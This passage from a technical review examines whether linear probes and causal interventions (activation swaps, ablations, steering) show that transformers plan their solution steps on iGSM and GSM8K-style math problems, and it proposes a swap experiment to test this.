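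| Direction | Decoding error | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The first probe decodes best, but swapping its direction does nothing, since the error is also 13.7 without any swap. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal component of the hidden states, the probe's weight is

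*w* = cov / (*σ²* + *λ*/*n*)

where cov is the component's covariance with the birth year, *σ²* its variance, *λ* the strength of the penalty and *n* the number of examples. Without a penalty, a component that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance, whether or not the model uses it.

Overfitting explains part of this result, because the first probe did worse than the second on new names. It can't explain a similar failure on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where the probe without a penalty remained about ten times more accurate on new sequences but steering along its directions had almost no effect. The theory covers probes that predict numbers, so it may not apply exactly to the iGSM probes, which predict categories.

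Transformers do appear to use some other information that probes can decode. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied transformers trained on sequences from interacting agents. Linear probes found representations of what the model could infer about each agent. When the researchers replaced these with representations from another sequence, the model predicted that sequence's next token almost as well as it normally predicts the next token of its own input.

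A probe can also miss information that is present. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-tested the arithmetic problems of Kudo and colleagues. At the end of the prompt, the same kind of probe read a number stated in the problem with only 59% accuracy, but comparing pairs of nearly identical problems recovered it every time. The re-test still supported their main conclusion. In all 40 pairs, swapping whole states before the written steps, from layer 12 on, never changed the intermediate value that the model later wrote.

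### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, build intervention into the definition of planning. A model plans for a word or concept if it has an internal representation of it that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to write the word or concept later, at least two tokens ahead.
- *Backward planning:* the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to it.

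Decoding a future word does not satisfy either condition. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but it doesn't need to plan. The second condition excludes cases where the model represents a later word but doesn't use it to choose the next one. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

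Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Only the largest model chose "an" reliably. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break down a layer's computation into features that each ideally stand for one concept. Setting the largest model's features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where it had been wrong. The effects on "a", the more common article, were close to zero.

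Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line often made the larger models end the second line with the new rhyme, which is forward planning. But with the last word removed, the second line written under steering made the new rhyme no easier to produce than the original second line did, so the models had not chosen the earlier words to lead up to it. Probes for the coming rhyme could not have shown whether the models chose those words to prepare for it.

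Ye and colleagues use "plan" more loosely than Hanna and Ameisen do. They infer planning from minimal solutions and accurate nece readings, both of which could occur even if the stored information had no causal effect. Their claim is stronger in another respect, because it covers the full list of necessary quantities, while Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires only one goal that shapes what comes before it.

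In iGSM, the question names the query, and a different question usually leads to different steps. A representation of the query therefore probably causes the model both to compute the query in the end and to compute its inputs first. That would meet both conditions of the causal definition even if the model chose each step only when it started a new sentence. A test of the stronger claim has to target a quantity that the question does not name, such as Film Backpack in the running example. If the model has planned for Film Backpack, changing the model's representation that Film Backpack is necessary should affect whether the model later computes it. It should also affect whether the model first computes Film Daypack, which Central Backpack depends on only through Film Backpack.

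### A correct algorithm that the model does not follow

The clearest warning against inferring an algorithm from probes comes from *Represented Is Not Computed*, in which researchers trained 10-layer transformers to extract digits. The model receives a number *N* from 0 to 999, a base *B* from 2 to 30 and a digit position *D*, and has to write

⌊*N* / *Bᴰ*⌋ mod *B*

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For *N* = 255 and *B* = 16, the answer is 15 at positions 0 and 1, and 0 at position 2. Three models trained from different starting weights averaged 99.8% accuracy on new combinations of number and base.

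The formula suggests an algorithm that computes *Bᴰ*, divides *N* by it, rounds down, then takes the remainder. The researchers used linear probes at every position and layer to look for each intermediate result. They report accuracy as *R²*, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Quantity | Best *R²* from hidden states | Where | *R²* from *N*, *B* and *D* alone |
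|---|---|---|---|
| *Bᴰ* | 1.00 | position of *D*, layer 0 | 0.25 |
| *N* / *Bᴰ* | 0.96 | position of *D*, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| ⌊*N* / *Bᴰ*⌋ | 0.96 | position of *D*, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| The answer | 0.94 | output, layer 9 | 0.33 |

The results become readable in the order the algorithm requires, and a linear model given only the three inputs does much worse. This evidence suggests but does not establish that the model computes the quotient at the position of *D* and sends it to the output.

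Probes could also read the intermediate results from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones, which was a first reason to doubt that the model uses what the probes read. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score for *Bᴰ* at layer 0, but at most 33% for the quotients at the position of *D*.

Next, the researchers stopped the output positions from attending to the position of *D*. Blocking this in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.8%, and blocking it in layers 2 to 9 left it at 91%. When they also included layer 1, accuracy fell to 35%. The output thus depends mostly on information taken from that position in very early layers. This does not fully rule out that the output uses the quotient, which probes can already partly read by then.

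In the decisive test, the researchers replaced what the output positions read from the position of *D* in every layer with what they would have read there in a donor problem, and left everything else unchanged. Suppose the original problem is to find digit 0 of 255 in base 16, and the donor problem is to find digit 0 of 200 in the same base. If the output received the quotient from the position of *D*, the swap should change the answer from 15 to 8.

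| The donor differs in | Original answer (%) | Donor's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100 | 0 |
| *B* | 100 | 0 |
| *D* | 0 | 99.8 |

Only *D* had any effect. The quotient depends on all three inputs, so the output can't be using the quotient that the probe reads there. A search for the attention connections that matter gave a similar result. About 20% of the connections were enough for 93% accuracy, and they carried *N*, *B* and *D* to the output along mostly separate routes.

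The researchers refute only the specific account that the probes suggested, in which the position of *D* passes a quotient to the output. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the model might still carry out something like the formula there. Emneby and colleagues found that probes with no penalty on large weights, like the ones used here, are unreliable guides to what a model uses. But the swap replaced everything the output reads from the position of *D*, so its result does not depend on the probe's direction.

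The argument for planning in iGSM has the same form as the one that failed here. Researchers know a correct procedure, tracing dependencies back from the query. They find its intermediate results in the hidden states, with distant quantities becoming readable in later layers, and infer that the model follows the procedure. The nece probe has one advantage over the quotient probes, because a network with random weights does not give similar accuracy. Training therefore probably produced the information, but this does not establish that the model uses it. Training also improved the readings of the quotient, and the swap showed that the output did not take the quotient from that position.

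### Probes combined with interventions

Two studies from 2026 ran causal tests of decoded structure on tasks closer to iGSM. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma et al., 2026) asked pretrained models to find the shortest path between nodes of a small binary tree. The models reasoned in writing and then stated the path. Two linear probes were applied to the hidden states at the nodes in that final path. One predicted the distance between two nodes in the tree, and the other predicted each node's depth. The probes received only the ten directions along which the hidden states varied most, which contained about 90% of the variance in most layers.

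The best model, with 14 billion weights, gave exactly the right path in 88.5% of cases. The distance probe was more accurate on these responses than on partly correct ones, and it worked fairly well on trees deeper than those it was trained on. The depth probe was weaker, with a correlation of 0.37 on test responses.

Dawes and colleagues then removed the six dimensions that the two probes read, in one layer, while the model solved the same problems again. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed six random dimensions. This control is weak because the probes could only use directions with high variance, while six random dimensions out of several thousand contain very little of what the state encodes. Removing the six directions of highest variance is a fairer comparison. This lowered accuracy about as much as removing the probed dimensions when the researchers chose the directions from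 the written reasoning as a whole, and somewhat more when they chose them from the path's nodes. The model relies on something in the probed subspace, but the experiment does not show that it relies on distance and depth in particular.

On the GSM8K word problems, Dawes and colleagues had another language model judge which reasoning steps depend on which. The correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. On problems the reasoning model had solved, removing the distance subspace lowered its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a random subspace. With about 364 solved problems, that is 20 failures against 10. A chat model of the same size lost 34 points, against 6 for the random subspace, which is much clearer evidence that the chat model depends on the distance subspace. On a third task, finding the common ancestor of two nodes, removal made 16 of 33 correct answers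 wrong and 16 of 49 wrong answers correct, so accuracy did not change.

Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not identify a unique cause. The timing also limits what the experiments show about planning, because the probes read the final path after the model has written out its reasoning. Replacing one node's depth with another's would be more informative than removing it, because if the model uses depth, the path should change in a predictable way.

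Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, made more use of swaps. They studied Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer pretrained model, on versions of GSM8K problems with different names and numbers. They propose that it solves these problems in four stages, which end at different layers:

| Stage | Last layer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stripping away the story | 22 | A probe for names from the story falls from 78% to 53%, about chance |
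| Choosing the operations | 36 | Swaps between problems |
| Filling in the numbers | 40 | A probe for the problem's numbers jumps to 77%, and swaps agree |
| Calculating | 80 | A probe for the answer reaches 93% |

The second stage is the closest to planning, and Qu and Gomes could not probe it directly. Several formulas can be equivalent, so there is no single correct label for the plan a model has formed. They instead paired problems with the same story and numbers, one of which required an extra operation. They copied the hidden states at all the words of the simpler problem into a run on the longer one, one layer at a time, and let the model write its solution. The size of the effect was

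*ρ* = (*ℓ*_patched − *ℓ*_recipient) / (*ℓ*_donor − *ℓ*_recipient)

where *ℓ* is the log-probability of the longer problem's correct answer. A value of 0 means that the swap changed nothing, and 1 means that the model did as it would on the donor problem. The effect was complete before layer 22 and fell to 0.21 by layer 36. So the later text takes most of what it needs about the operations from the problem's words before layer 36.

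This shows in which layers the model chooses its operations, but not when. The model writes its solution over many tokens and can attend to the problem again at each one. The drop between layers 22 and 36 could occur whether the model chose all its operations before writing or chose each one when it reached that step.

In a second experiment, Qu and Gomes gave the model a finished solution that lacked the extra operation and swapped only the hidden state at its last token. The swap's effect on the model's readiness to state its answer rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36. The swapped state therefore affects whether the model treats the solution as complete. This is causal evidence about required steps, but it concerns the end of a solution, and the claim about iGSM is about the beginning.

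Qu and Gomes also examined irrelevant information, which plays a similar role to unneeded quantities in iGSM. Adding a distracting clause lowered accuracy from 95% to 78%. They identified 297 attention heads in layers 23 to 36 that noticeably raised or lowered the probability that the model would use the distracting number. Turning these heads off reduced accuracy on problems the model normally solved to 2%, while turning off 297 random heads from other layers left it at 98%. Of the failures they examined, 91% involved wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% for the random heads. Doubling the output of the 134 heads that lowered the probability of using the distracting number corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for random heads.

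These effects are large, and the labeled failures support the view that the heads help choose operations. But all the random heads came from outside layers 23 to 36. Unselected heads from those layers would have been a stricter control, since disrupting any heads there might cause the same failures. Doubling the heads that favored the distraction also corrected 33% of the wrong answers, so their role is more complicated than the classification suggests.

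### The missing experiment on iGSM

No one appears to have published an intervention on the representations of nece, dep or can_next in a model trained on iGSM. In their regeneration experiments, Ye and colleagues used probe readings to delete sentences, which changes the text and not the hidden states. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) used swaps to trace how models do multi-step arithmetic without writing the steps, and Kudo and colleagues kept the written steps fixed, so neither experiment could show how a model selects which step to write.

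The obvious experiment is to swap hidden states between two questions about the same description and check the first step of the solution. In the running example, every question that takes more than one step requires both Dance Daypack and Film Messenger, so the example needs a small change. Suppose instead that Central Film is 4 more than Dance Daypack, and Film Daypack is 12 more than Film Messenger. A solution for Central Film must start with Dance Daypack, and a solution for Film Daypack must start with Film Messenger.

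In the problem-first format, the description comes before the question, so the two runs have the same hidden states until the question begins. The researcher would copy the states at the question's tokens from the Film Daypack run into the Central Film run, starting at a middle layer, because copying them from the first layer on would amount to replacing the question. The swap should also leave out the word "Define", because the last hidden state there directly determines the first name the model writes.

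If the model then starts with Film Messenger, it uses something in the copied states. That could be the list of necessary quantities, or only the identity of the query, from which the model works out the first step at "Define". A second swap can distinguish these explanations by keeping the question the same and changing the description. Both runs ask for Central Film, but in the donor's description Central Film is 4 more than Film Messenger, while the recipient keeps its own description.

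| What the model uses from the question's hidden states | First step after swapping questions | First step after swapping between descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A worked-out list of necessary quantities | Film Messenger | Film Messenger |
| Only which quantity is the query | Film Messenger | Dance Daypack |
| Nothing from the swapped layers | Dance Daypack | Dance Daypack |

If the model plans in the sense of Ye and colleagues, the result should match the first row. If the probes can read the list but the model doesn't use it, the result should match one of the other two.

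Even the outcome in the first row would not prove that the model had a full list, since it may have worked out only the first step in advance. The second step would help distinguish these cases. After Film Messenger, a model following the donor's list has only Central Film left and would probably attempt it before it is ready. A model that had prepared only one step would return to the recipient's description and compute Dance Daypack. Longer problems would make a better test because the two descriptions could differ several links away from the query, so copying the query's own definition would not be enough to change the first step.

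The experiment also needs a control in which the donor has different numbers but the same dependencies. That swap should leave the order of steps unchanged, and if it doesn't, the swap itself is disrupting the model. Repeating the main swaps at different layers would show where the information becomes available. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a similar procedure that replaces all hidden states up to a given position at one layer and measures how much the prediction changes.

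### Why V-probing gives no direction to change

A more targeted experiment would keep the query fixed and change only whether the model represents one quantity as necessary. With an ordinary linear probe, a researcher could try this by moving the hidden state along the probe's weight vector. But the nece probe's weight vector applies to the last layer's state at END, a token that does not occur when the model solves a problem.

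Changing the state at END would not help either. In a transformer, later positions use a token's states only from layers below the last one. The last layer's state is used only to predict the next token, so changing it at END could affect only what the model writes after END, not the solution. The probe uses the same direction for "necessary" for every quantity, because the appended text supplies the quantity's name. Adding that direction to the question's last hidden state would therefore have no clear meaning, since it would not specify which quantity should become necessary.

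The bilinear probe described earlier would provide a separate direction for each quantity. It computes the score *aᵀMq* from the state *a* at a quantity's definition and the state *q* at the end of the question. For a given quantity, the score rises fastest when *q* moves along *Mᵀa*. A researcher could move *q* against the direction for Film Messenger and check whether the model still computes that quantity. Given the results of Emneby and colleagues, it would be sensible to train probes with several penalty strengths, choose among them by their effect on the solution, and test the chosen probe on new problems.
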